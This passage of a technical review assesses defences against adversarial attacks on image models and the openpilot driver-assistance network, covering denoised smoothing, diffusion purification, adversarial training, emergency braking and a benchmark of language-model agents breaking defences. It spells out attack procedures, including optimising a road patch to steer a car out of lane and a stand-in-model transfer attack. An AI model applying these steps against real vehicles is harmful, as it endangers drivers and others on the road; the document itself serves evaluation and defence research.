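DAD needs the target model's raw class scores, which many services do not return. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022) proposes DBMA for models that the defender can only query. The defender first trains a generator to produce synthetic pictures that the target model classifies confidently, and a stand-in model to copy the target's answers on those pictures. DBMA then uses a wavelet transform to split each picture into a coarse part and many detail coefficients, each tied to a location in the picture. It keeps the coarse part and the largest 16% of the detail coefficients. Another network, trained using the stand-in, restores some of the lost detail before the picture goes to the target model.

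On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.55% to 40.56% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.58% to 73.77%. The test was fairer than DAD's in one respect, because the simulated attacker copied the whole defended system, including the filter, and computed the attacks on that copy. These were still only transfer attacks, so their strength depended on the copy. When the attacker's copy used a smaller network, the same defence scored 50.63%. A better copy, or an attack that queries the defended system directly, might reduce accuracy below 40.56%.

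### A denoiser in front of a smoothed model

Randomised smoothing works poorly on most shipped models, because they have not learned to recognise noisy pictures. Salman and colleagues smoothed an ordinary network trained on ImageNet and could certify only 4% of test pictures at radius 0.5. To address this, they put a denoiser in front of the model. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy, the unchanged model classifies the result, and the procedure takes the vote as before.

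The denoiser only has to remove random noise that the defender added at a known strength, and does not have to recognise an attack. The smoothing theorem applies to the denoiser and the model as a single unit, so the certificate also covers adaptive attacks.

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers $D$ with two objectives. One minimises the squared difference between the denoised and clean pictures,

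$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x+\eta)-x\rVert^2,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

and needs only unlabelled pictures. The other trains the denoiser so that the model gives $D(x+\eta)$ the same answer as it gives $x$. It needs no true labels either, because the model's own answers take their place. Denoisers trained this way left strange artefacts in the pictures but produced better certificates.

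On ImageNet, the best denoiser raised the share of images certified at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The share was 31% when the defender had no access to the model's weights and trained the denoiser through stand-in models, so lacking the weights made little difference here. A network trained on noisy images from the start reached 52%.

Salman and colleagues also tried the method on four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the models behind them. On all four, they certified more pictures with a denoiser than without one. To save money, they used only 100 test pictures and 100 noisy copies of each. At the 99.9% confidence level usual for smoothing, 100 copies with $\sigma=0.25$ can certify a radius of at most 0.375, even if every copy gets the same answer.

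Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, obtained much better results with models that anyone could download. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing noise of many different strengths from pictures. In training it sees pictures of the form

$$\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

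where a smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. To match the noise used in smoothing, the defender chooses $\alpha$ so that $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, with $\sigma$ measured on the diffusion model's colour scale, and multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt\alpha$. The diffusion model then estimates the clean picture in one step.

Denoising noisy copies of each picture and passing them to an accurate public classifier certified 71.1% of ImageNet test pictures at radius 0.5 without any retraining. The share fell to 54.3% at radius 1 and 13.1% at radius 3, where the method was hardly better than the original smoothed models. Denoising and classifying one noisy copy took 1.5 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so the method is even less practical for a car's camera than ordinary smoothing. Its radii are also still far too small to cover a printed patch.

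*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) applies the approach to audio by putting a pretrained diffusion model in front of an unchanged classifier. It reports better certificates than ordinary smoothing, except at small radii for one noise level. The approach remains a standard starting point for images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, also builds its classifiers from a diffusion denoiser.

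### When the denoiser learned from other pictures

An outsider who wants to protect openpilot this way needs a denoiser, but the public ones were trained mostly on photographs unlike dashboard camera frames. The certificate would remain valid even with a poor denoiser. But the denoised frames might differ so much from the model's training data that its outputs vary across noisy copies of the same frame, and the smoothed model then abstains.

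Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give a simple expression for what the denoiser gets wrong. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise in a copy and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the denoiser's estimate of it, the denoised picture is

$$\hat x=x+\sigma(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon).$$

A perfect estimate of the noise recovers the clean picture, and any error in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.25$, an estimate that is off by a fifth of the typical noise leaves a colour value wrong by about 13 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that denoised pictures were further from the originals as the noise increased, even though the denoiser and the pictures were well matched.

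Neither Salman and colleagues nor Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested a denoiser on a different kind of picture from those it was trained on. The test on commercial services also used ImageNet pictures and denoisers trained on ImageNet. That experiment suggests that the denoiser need not share the target model's training data. It doesn't show what happens when the denoiser is unsuited to the pictures in use, which is the more likely problem for an outsider with dashboard video.

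A denoiser can fail badly outside the conditions it was trained for. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues trained one on a single noise level, $\sigma=0.25$, and a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 79.0% of the denoised images at that level but 16.2% at $\sigma=0.5$. Only the noise level was unfamiliar in this test, so the figures are indirect evidence about unfamiliar images and don't predict the effect of a change from ImageNet photographs to road scenes.

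Certified accuracy also depends on the classifier behind the diffusion model. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 certified 55.7% of images at radius 0.5, and 63.8% after fine-tuning on denoised images. A larger network, pretrained on many more images, gained less from fine-tuning, going from 63.0% to 65.5%. Hedayatnia and colleagues also retrain the classifier, using noise chosen to make the denoiser's errors as harmful as possible, and report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When the model's training data is withheld, either kind of retraining brings back the problems of using a substitute dataset.

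More dangerously, the denoiser can remove or invent objects. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found that diffusion models tend to make up content when a picture is very noisy, sometimes turning it into a picture of another class. A denoiser trained mostly on open motorways might likewise replace a stopped car with empty road. If it did so in nearly every noisy copy of a frame, the system would report a wrong distance with a large certified radius, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable. An evaluator can test for this without the withheld data by running the denoiser on fresh labelled frames, including rare ones, and checking the answers before looking at the certificates.

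### Purification under adaptive attack

Diffusion purification uses the same kind of generative model but takes no vote. It adds enough noise to an incoming picture to mask the attacker's pattern, removes the noise, usually in many small steps, and passes the result to the model once. This takes much less computation than smoothing with thousands of copies, but it provides no certificate, so its robustness has to be tested with attacks. According to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, Weili Nie and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a source of strong robustness, as measured with existing attack algorithms.

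The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack but weak enough to preserve the object in the picture. Repeated denoising with fresh noise at each step also tends to produce sharp pictures with invented details. Some of this damage is avoidable. On very noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% with one-step denoising to 53.8% with a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise, though they measured this without an attacker.

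Purification is also awkward to attack, which makes it easy to overrate. Its random noise changes the gradient from run to run, and the gradient can vanish or explode over many steps. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that pose similar difficulties. All of them do extra computation on each input, either to clean the image or to adjust the network to it. The attacker knew everything about the defence except its random numbers. The table gives five of the nine results, all on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps, or up to 2 for the defence that corrects internal activations.

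| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Network without the defence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification with a score-based generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Purification with a self-supervised objective | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Correction of internal activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Purification that uses extra pictures | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
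| An added layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

All nine papers overstated their defence's robustness. Four of the defences, including the last two in the table, made an already robust network slightly worse. Comparing each defence only with an undefended network would have hidden this, because most of the robustness came from the adversarially trained network to which the defence was added.

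The first row is the most relevant to diffusion purification, because score-based generative models are closely related to diffusion models. The re-measured figure, 33.7%, is less than half of the reported one. It is still well above the zero measured for the network alone, so this purifier may have some real effect, although 33.7% is only an upper bound. The result may not hold for newer diffusion models, which are better at removing noise, but it is a good reason to distrust any purification result that was not tested by attacking the complete system.

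The original evaluation of the defence with the differential equation relied partly on replaying AutoAttack pictures computed on the network without the added layer. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails, and it failed often because the network was already robust, so most of the replayed pictures were clean. The defence scored 60.9% on them in the re-test. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead replayed pictures that pushed the network as hard as possible towards a wrong answer, the score fell to 52.2%. An evaluator who replays attacks should at least check how many of the pictures have changed.

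### Automating adaptive attacks

Adaptive evaluation takes expert time because each new defence may need a different attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work. They searched ten years of papers and found 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a teaching course.

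An agent built on a language model receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it may change them. It can write and run programs, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program can check this, and neither the agent nor the checker needs the model's training data.

The best agent on the real defences used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. It got 31 to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22, but a simple one-step attack worked on only 13. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but fewer than ten of the real ones. Untidy research code caused much of the difficulty. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions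 missing from that version.

These language models date from early 2025, and later ones are far better at long programming tasks, so the 11 of 51 is an outdated estimate of what agents can do. The cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence depending on the model. An outside evaluator could reasonably run such an agent on every added defence before paying an expert to attack it.

When an agent breaks a defence, anyone can verify the result by running the altered pictures through it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues caution that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences, so a success in the benchmark does not prove that the original method is broken. An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence, since the agent may have been unable to run the code. The success criterion is also coarse. A defence whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% counts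 as unbroken, even though the attack works on almost half of the pictures the defence normally gets right.

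## Defence tests on openpilot, a driving model with public weights and private data

Researchers have tested input filters, diffusion purification and adversarial training on openpilot. They have also simulated the emergency braking that might still prevent a crash after an attack has fooled the network. Of these, only adversarial training is badly hampered by the lack of comma.ai's data, because it changes the weights. The other tests need only the released network and some driving frames, real or simulated. The openpilot versions named in these studies run from 0.5.9 to 0.9.7, so they all predate the current driving policy, which was trained inside a world model.

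### Filters that leave normal driving intact

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked the lane-centring function of openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. Their attacker lays a printed patch, made to look like a dirty road repair, that is 5.4 metres wide and up to 36 metres long. The patch may use only shades of grey, must be darker than the lane lines and must leave them visible. The attack succeeds if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. To leave its lane, the car must drift 0.735 metres sideways on a motorway or 0.285 metres on a local road.

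Fooling a single frame achieves almost nothing. Openpilot limits how fast the steering angle can change, so one bad frame at 45 mph moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch has to keep working while the car drifts and the camera sees the road from new positions. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the drift on recorded video:

1. Paste the patch into a recorded frame, seen from above, and convert the result back to the camera's view.

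2. Run openpilot on the frame and pass its steering angle to a simple model of the car's motion.

3. Shift and rotate the next recorded frame to match the car's new position, and repeat.

4. After the whole clip, change the patch along the gradient of a function that rewards bending the predicted path, and start again. The steering software has no usable gradient of its own.

The evaluation used 40 ten-second clips from comma2k19, with one attack to the left and one to the right on each clip, for 80 scenarios. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the patch had to be, and successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average.

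Sato and colleagues then put five filters in front of the network: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added Gaussian noise, a median blur, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses each frame and rebuilds it). They tested several versions of each filter, such as blur windows from 5 to 20 pixels wide, and counted how often the attack succeeded and how often the car stayed in its lane without an attack. Every filter could stop attacks in some versions, but those versions also made the car leave its lane in normal driving. In the versions that did not affect normal driving, 99 to 100% of the attacks still succeeded.

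These results are strong evidence against the filters whether the attack was static or adaptive, because an attacker who designed the patch with the filter in mind could only do better. The standard for normal driving was also lenient. The 40 clips total less than seven minutes, so a filter that sent the car out of its lane once an hour would probably have passed, yet no filter was useful. The missing training data matters only for the autoencoder, which is supposed to make each frame more like the images the network was trained on, and an outsider has to guess what those were.

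Sato and colleagues suggest that the filters failed because they were designed for faint digital noise, and a road patch is large and visible. But filters did no better against faint noise in a later test of openpilot's cruise control. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has installed malicious software on a device running openpilot 0.8.9. The software changes the pixels showing the car ahead, by at most about 4 steps out of 255, so that the car seems further away and openpilot accelerates towards it.

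A new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, which leaves too little time for a full attack. The attack software therefore keeps the pattern from the previous frame, moves and resizes it to follow the car ahead, and improves it a little. It starts only when openpilot is already close to the other car and catching up. In the simulator CARLA, with no safety features, all 1,000 attacked runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.7% of runs with random patterns.

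Zhou and colleagues tested four of the same filters, leaving out the autoencoder. With added noise or a median blur, the attack succeeded in every run at every setting, and the filters caused dangerous situations even without an attack. JPEG compression and fewer colour levels reduced the attack's success at some settings, but those settings made normal driving dangerous. At settings where normal driving stayed safe, the attack succeeded every time. The two studies used different openpilot versions, driving functions and threat models, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two tests of the same attack.

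### Errors in the distance to the car ahead

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of defences on openpilot in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran Supercombo on comma2k19 video and placed the attacks on the part of the frame showing the car ahead. They do not name the openpilot version, although comma.ai has used the name Supercombo for several different networks.

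The tests use four attacks. Gaussian noise is random and does not depend on the network. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, while Auto-PGD takes many steps and adjusts their size as it goes. CAP-Attack is the frame-by-frame method of Zhou and colleagues. The error is the network's distance estimate on the attacked frame minus its estimate on the clean one, so a positive error means that the attack makes the car ahead seem further away. The table gives the mean error under Auto-PGD, the strongest of the four, for cars at different distances.

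| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.43 m | 8.11 m | 8.49 m | none |
| Median blur | 25.57 m | 6.65 m | 1.37 m | 2.20 m | about 20 ms |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.87 m | 7.89 m | 0.75 m | 0.94 m | about 20 ms |
| Randomisation (resizing, padding, noise) | 5.04 m | −0.20 m | −11.56 m | −21.25 m | about 20 ms |
| Diffusion purification | 4.98 m | −1.05 m | −3.90 m | −3.77 m | 1–2 s |
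| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 m | 2.91 m | 3.42 m | 1.47 m | none |

Blurring and reducing the colour levels barely help at close range, where an error matters most. In tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues, the median blur reduced the mean error within 20 metres by 0.7 metres under FGSM and by 8.9 metres under Auto-PGD. At longer distances, it never reduced the mean error by more than 7 metres under either attack. These results do not support the claim in their discussion that the blur removed more than 10 metres of error under both attacks.

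Diffusion purification looks much better but is far too slow. Openpilot handles 20 frames a second, so a defence that takes one to two seconds per frame falls 20 to 40 frames behind. At 60 mph, the car covers 27 to 54 metres in that time. Even the simple filters take two-fifths of the 50 milliseconds available for each frame, before the network runs.

The results under Gaussian noise show what the defences cost when there is hardly any attack, because this noise barely affects the undefended network.

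| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m | 0.14 m |
| Median blur | −0.02 m | −0.12 m | −0.89 m | −1.89 m |
| Fewer colour levels | 1.66 m | −0.53 m | −2.33 m | −2.57 m |
| Randomisation | 4.51 m | −0.21 m | −11.44 m | −24.18 m |
| Diffusion purification | −1.06 m | −1.33 m | −4.32 m | −5.27 m |
| Mixed adversarial training | 0.25 m | 0.02 m | −0.02 m | −43.04 m |

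Diffusion purification makes distant cars appear about 5 metres closer, with or without a serious attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the generative model slightly distorts the image. With randomisation, the errors are almost the same under noise as under Auto-PGD, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the defence itself.

### What a mean error can hide

All of these figures are averages of signed errors:

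$$\bar e=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i+\delta_i)-f(x_i)\big).$$

A mean error can hide large individual errors, because +40 metres on one frame and −40 metres on another average to zero. Something like this seems to have happened in the randomisation results. Their mean error is only −0.20 metres for cars 20 to 40 metres away, but +5 metres for closer cars and −12 metres for more distant ones.

Suppose the cars in each range are, on average, at its midpoint. Cars that the network places at 10, 30, 50 and 70 metres on clean frames would then appear at about 15, 30, 38 and 49 metres after randomisation. Randomisation pulls all the estimates towards a middle value, and the error is near zero around 30 metres because the estimates before and after are about equal there. A network that always output 30 metres would also have a mean error near zero in the range centred on that distance.

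The standard deviation $s$ of the errors would expose most of this, because the root-mean-square error is

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i^2}=\sqrt{\bar e^{\,2}+s^2}.$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues do not report the standard deviation of the error, but Zhou and colleagues do for their own test on comma2k19. Their random patterns caused a mean error of 0.15 metres with a standard deviation of 2.56 metres, so the typical error was about 2.6 metres, 17 times the mean.

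Robust accuracy can't be calculated from a mean error. After mixed adversarial training, the mean error is 5.84 metres. If the tolerance were 5 metres and every frame were off by 5.84 metres, all of them would fail. If 85% of frames had no error and 15% were off by 39 metres, the mean would be almost the same, but 85% of frames would pass under these attacks. The two cases would also need different remedies, since a system might detect a few huge jumps in the estimate more easily than a small constant error.

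The errors are measured against the network's own estimate on the clean frame, so they show only how consistent its estimates are. A shift of 34 metres still means that at least one estimate was far off, but the small shifts that remain after a defence do not show whether either estimate was right.

The averages also vary a lot between studies. Zhou and colleagues ran CAP-Attack on 200 comma2k19 videos with a clear view of the car ahead, using the same reference. Their mean errors were 18.65 metres when that car was within 20 metres and 16.15 metres when it was 20 to 40 metres away. Chen, Wang and colleagues report 29.62 and 6.73 metres for the same attack and dataset. The choice of frames, the attack settings or the network version could explain the difference. A gap of several metres between defences from two different papers is therefore not evidence that one is better.

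### Adversarial training on public footage

To retrain Supercombo, Chen, Wang and colleagues made 9,600 attacked frames with each of the four attacks. They trained a separate network on each set and tested it on the other three. For the mixed version, they trained on a random quarter of each set, again 9,600 frames in total, and tested on another random quarter. The table gives the mean errors for cars within 20 metres.

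| Training frames | FGSM | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 18.34 m | 34.45 m | 29.62 m |
| Gaussian noise | 4.21 m | 7.43 m | 5.90 m |
| FGSM | not reported | 16.83 m | 12.51 m |
| Auto-PGD | 2.92 m | not reported | 6.50 m |
| CAP-Attack | 3.31 m | 7.78 m | not reported |
| Mixed | 4.17 m | 5.84 m | 4.89 m |

Adversarial training reduced the mean error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 5.84 metres, and Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that it is a straightforward and effective defence. However, they used a static attack, generating the attacked frames beforehand and not recomputing them against the retrained networks. Patterns that exploit one network's exact weights often become much less effective when the weights change, even if new patterns would fool the new network just as easily. So 5.84 metres is a lower limit on the mean error that an attacker could cause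 by attacking the retrained network directly.

The attacked frames also stayed fixed during training, unlike in standard adversarial training, so the network could learn to ignore those particular patterns without becoming robust to others.

There is no control network fine-tuned on clean frames, but the network trained on Gaussian noise comes close to one. Random noise hardly disturbed the original Supercombo, so training on noisy frames should be much like ordinary fine-tuning on comma2k19. Yet it reduced the error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 7.43 metres, a drop of 27.0 metres compared with 28.6 for mixed training. Under FGSM, the noise-trained and mixed-trained networks are nearly equal, at 4.21 and 4.17 metres.

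Training on noise can make a network somewhat less sensitive to small changes, so part of the 27 metres may be real robustness. But the network trained on FGSM frames did much worse than the one trained on noise, with an error of 16.83 metres under Auto-PGD. If the improvement came mainly from learning from attacks, the FGSM network should have done better. It seems more likely that most of the gain at close range came simply from changing the weights, which made the saved patterns less effective. Mixed training has a clearer advantage at longer distances. At 20 to 40 metres, its error under Auto-PGD is 2.91 metres, against 6.83 for the network trained on noise.

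The test frames were not independent of the training frames either. At 20 frames a second, 9,600 frames are only eight minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. Suppose that the frames are consecutive, that all four attacks used the same ones, and that the random quarters were independent. A given test frame could then also appear in the training set under three other attacks, and its two neighbours under all four. The chance that at least one of these eleven possibilities occurred is about

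$$1-0.75^{11}\approx 96\%.$$

The mixed network had therefore probably seen nearly every test scene in training. The networks trained on a single attack may have seen all of them, because the other three sets apparently show the same scenes. This overlap can greatly inflate measured robustness, as it did for the image classifiers. Splitting the data by drive would have avoided it.

The strangest result is the mixed network's mean error of −43.04 metres under Gaussian noise, for cars that the original network places 60 to 80 metres away. On average, a car at 70 metres would seem to be at 27, which could make openpilot brake hard for no reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training improved robustness at close range and reduced it at longer distances. But the same network's mean error at this distance is only 1.47 metres under Auto-PGD, 0.16 under FGSM and 0.79 under CAP-Attack.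 A general weakness at long range should have shown up there too, unless large positive and negative errors cancelled out.

A misprint or a few frames with enormous errors could also explain the figure. If it is correct, the network probably fails on ordinary distant cars, since frames with this noise are close to clean ones. Errors on clean frames would show whether it does, but the paper does not report them for the retrained driving networks. It also does not specify whether the reference after retraining is the original network's clean estimate or the retrained network's own. If it is the retrained network's own, a network that is wrong about every clean frame could still score well.

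An outsider could fix all of these problems using only the public weights and footage, by recomputing the attacks, splitting the video by drive and tuning a copy of the network on clean frames. The problems therefore don't come from comma.ai withholding its training data. But without that data, even a flawless repeat of the tests would describe only a model derived from Supercombo, not what comma.ai could achieve with its own recordings.

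### A warning from the stop-sign test

Chen, Wang and colleagues ran a parallel test on YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, using 416 pictures of stop signs. They measured detection quality with mAP50, a standard score for which higher is better. How the attacks ranked in this test is a reason for caution about their settings.

| Attack | No defence | After median blur | After diffusion purification |
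|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 70.5% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| FGSM | 72.7% | 85.5% | 97.8% |
| Auto-PGD | 95.1% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| RP2 (printable stickers) | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.7% |

Auto-PGD did the least harm of the four, and random noise did the most. Auto-PGD takes many gradient steps, so with the same limit on the changes it should do at least as much damage as a single-step attack, and far more than noise generated without using the network. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that Auto-PGD appears to have limited effect on this task, and suggest that this left the filters little room to improve the results.

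More likely, something was wrong with the attack. It may, for example, have maximised a quantity that hardly affects detection, or had a much smaller limit than the noise. An evaluator who sees such a ranking should repair the attack before testing any defence. The 99.5% score after purification is almost no evidence of robustness to Auto-PGD, because the detector already scored 95.1% without purification. The distance results do not have this problem, since Auto-PGD was the strongest attack there.

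Retraining could also make the detector worse. Training on the sticker attack lowered its score under FGSM from 72.7% to 40.8% and under random noise from 70.5% to 55.1%. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the stickers. They also tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal representations to different versions of the same picture. This kept the score on clean pictures above 99% but raised the score under FGSM only modestly, to between 75.7% and 79.7%.

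### Emergency braking and the driver

A wrong distance estimate causes a crash only if nothing else stops the car. Emergency braking usually depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the braking system uses the same attacked estimate as the cruise control, both fail at the same time.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated a driver assistance system built around openpilot 0.9.7. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the system brakes at 90% force when the time to collision falls below $v/3.8$ seconds, and at full force below $v/9.8$ seconds. At 50 mph, these thresholds are 5.9 and 2.3 seconds. If the car ahead is 19 metres away and moving at 30 mph, the gap closes at 8.9 metres per second, so the time to collision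 is 2.1 seconds and the system brakes fully. The simulated attack adds 38 metres to the estimated distance at this range, so the system calculates a time to collision of 6.4 seconds and does not brake.

Zhou and colleagues had earlier built a similar braking system around openpilot version 0.8.9. Both studies also included openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking, and a simulated driver who reacts 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible problem. The table shows the share of crashes that these measures prevented when the attack targeted the distance to the car ahead.

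| Emergency braking | Zhou and colleagues | Chen, Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own, unattacked sensor | 51.3% | 100% |
| Uses the attacked data | 17.4% | 50.8% |
| Switched off | 17.4% | 45.0% |

The attack by Zhou and colleagues still succeeded in 48.7% of runs when emergency braking had its own camera, compared with 82.6% when braking shared the attacked camera or was off. With a separate camera, the brakes engaged in every run, but often too late because the attack changed the car's speed so gradually.

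Both studies find that an independent sensor helps a lot, but their estimates of how much differ. They used different simulators, speeds and openpilot versions, and they produced the attack differently. Zhou and colleagues computed patterns against the network while the car was driving. Chen, Xiao and colleagues did not attack the network. They added 10 to 38 metres to its output, based on errors reported for the older version. Their study shows what would happen if a patch caused such errors in openpilot 0.9.7, but it does not test whether a patch can cause them.

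The paper describes openpilot as highly vulnerable to adversarial patches, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Every attacked run without safety measures ended in an accident, but openpilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack. Ten of those 12 accidents happened in the 20 runs in which the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

The results also depend on the simulated driver. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the driver watches the camera picture on openpilot's screen and intervenes if the average change to the patch area exceeds 15%. Lowering this threshold to 1% reduced the attack's success rate from 82.6% to 20.4%, and at 0.5% it fell to zero. Few real drivers would notice changes this small. When Zhou and colleagues showed videos of the faintest patterns to 30 people, none said they would take over.

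Emergency braking is less effective against attacks on the steering. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues altered the predicted curve of the road, a driver alone prevented 48.3% of accidents. Adding the command limits and emergency braking with independent sensors raised this only to 53.3%. Shortening the driver's reaction time to one second helped more, preventing 77.5% of accidents.

When attacks targeted both distance and steering, a driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but all the measures combined prevented only 51.7%. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which had priority and overrode the driver's steering. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the driver and command limits prevented only 38.3% without emergency braking.

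Radar could provide an independent distance estimate. Zhou and colleagues added a simulated radar to openpilot, which takes a weighted average of the radar and camera estimates. This reduced the distance errors but did not prevent the collisions, because the average still included part of the camera's error and they had kept the pattern within the range of noise that the combining step allows for. A separate braking system that relies on its own sensor does not have this weakness.

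Only a few trials have used real cars. Sato and colleagues drove a Toyota Camry at about 28 mph along a lane with cardboard boxes beside it. The car ran openpilot and had Toyota's own emergency braking. For safety, they fed openpilot the network outputs recorded in a simulated attack instead of laying a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. The emergency brakes never engaged. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

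Zhou and colleagues ran their attack on a Lexus approaching a dummy car made of plastic pipe with a photograph on the back. The Lexus hit the dummy even though its factory emergency braking was on, and the warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact. The dummy's cardboard and plastic reflect radar far less than a real car does, so the emergency braking might do better in traffic. The trials still show that the wrong outputs reach the wheels and pedals, which a test on recorded frames cannot show.

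### What carries over to the current models

The case for a separate braking sensor depends least on how comma.ai trained the network, because a braking system with its own sensor calculates time to collision the same way whichever version of openpilot is driving. The percentages still have to be measured again for each version, because they depend on how quickly openpilot accelerates when an attack fools it.

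Simple filters will probably fail on the current network too, because a filter mild enough to preserve lane lines will generally also preserve a patch that covers metres of road. But the current network could be more or less sensitive to blur than version 0.7.0, so the 99 to 100% figure can't be assumed to apply to it. Repeating the test requires only the current weights and some frames.

Patches need to be recomputed for each version of the model. Sato and colleagues attacked three versions of openpilot whose networks differed considerably, ranging from 1.6 million to 4.2 million parameters. Patches computed for each version succeeded in 90 to 100% of scenarios, but a patch computed for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. Because patches often failed to transfer even though the networks shared a weakness, the failure of these same patches on the current model would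 be poor evidence that comma.ai had fixed the problem.

The steering attack is worth repeating on the current policy because the policy has learned from examples in which a straying car returns to its path. The road patch works by letting small errors build up over many frames, and the policy might correct this drift before the car leaves the lane. But the patch also changes the policy's estimate of where the path is, so the correction could go in the wrong direction. Recorded frames can't show which would happen, because the policy's steering doesn't affect the car's movement in them.

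A recent simulation suggests that lane-keeping may still be fragile even without an attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, drove openpilot in the CARLA simulator past tyre marks, shadows, reflections and other things that resemble lane lines. In one scene, tyre marks led it into a wall. On damaged road, it deviated by more than 0.285 metres in 92% of frames. Zhang and colleagues do not name the openpilot version. They also give no comparable figure for the undamaged road, so the simulator's artificial images may have caused some of the deviation. Their defence improved other lane-detection models by about 4 percentage points, but they did not try it on openpilot.

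Chen, Wang and colleagues report mean errors in the estimated distance to the car ahead, and these results are the hardest to carry over to newer versions of openpilot. By version 0.11, the learned policy used this estimate only as a fallback, so a patch that adds 30 metres to it might not change the car's speed at all. An attacker would look for patterns that make the policy accelerate, and a defence that stabilises the distance estimate might do nothing against them. A new test should attack the planned acceleration and count how often the car ends up too close to the one in front.

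## Attacks from stand-in models and tests on commercial cars

openpilot is unusual among driving systems because anyone can download its weights. With a closed system, an evaluator usually has to attack a stand-in model and then try the altered inputs on the target model. Such a transfer attack needs only one response from the target per altered input, so it works even on a car whose only visible output is a road-sign symbol on the dashboard.

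### Training a stand-in

1. Choose substitute inputs, such as public photographs of road signs.

2. Send them to the target model and record its answers.

3. Train the stand-in to give the same answers.

4. Compute attacks on the stand-in, using its gradients.

5. Try the altered inputs on the target, along with the unaltered ones, and count how many answers change.

If the target accepts too few queries for step 2, the evaluator can download a public model that performs the same task, or train one on public labelled data. The withheld training data would help mainly in step 1, because without it the evaluator has to guess which inputs to send to the target.

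Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that a handful of inputs can be enough to start. They had the online service MetaMind train a classifier on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, then played an attacker who sees only the label that the service returns. This attacker began with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and trained a first stand-in $F$ on the service's labels $O(x)$. Each round then added a shifted copy of every picture:

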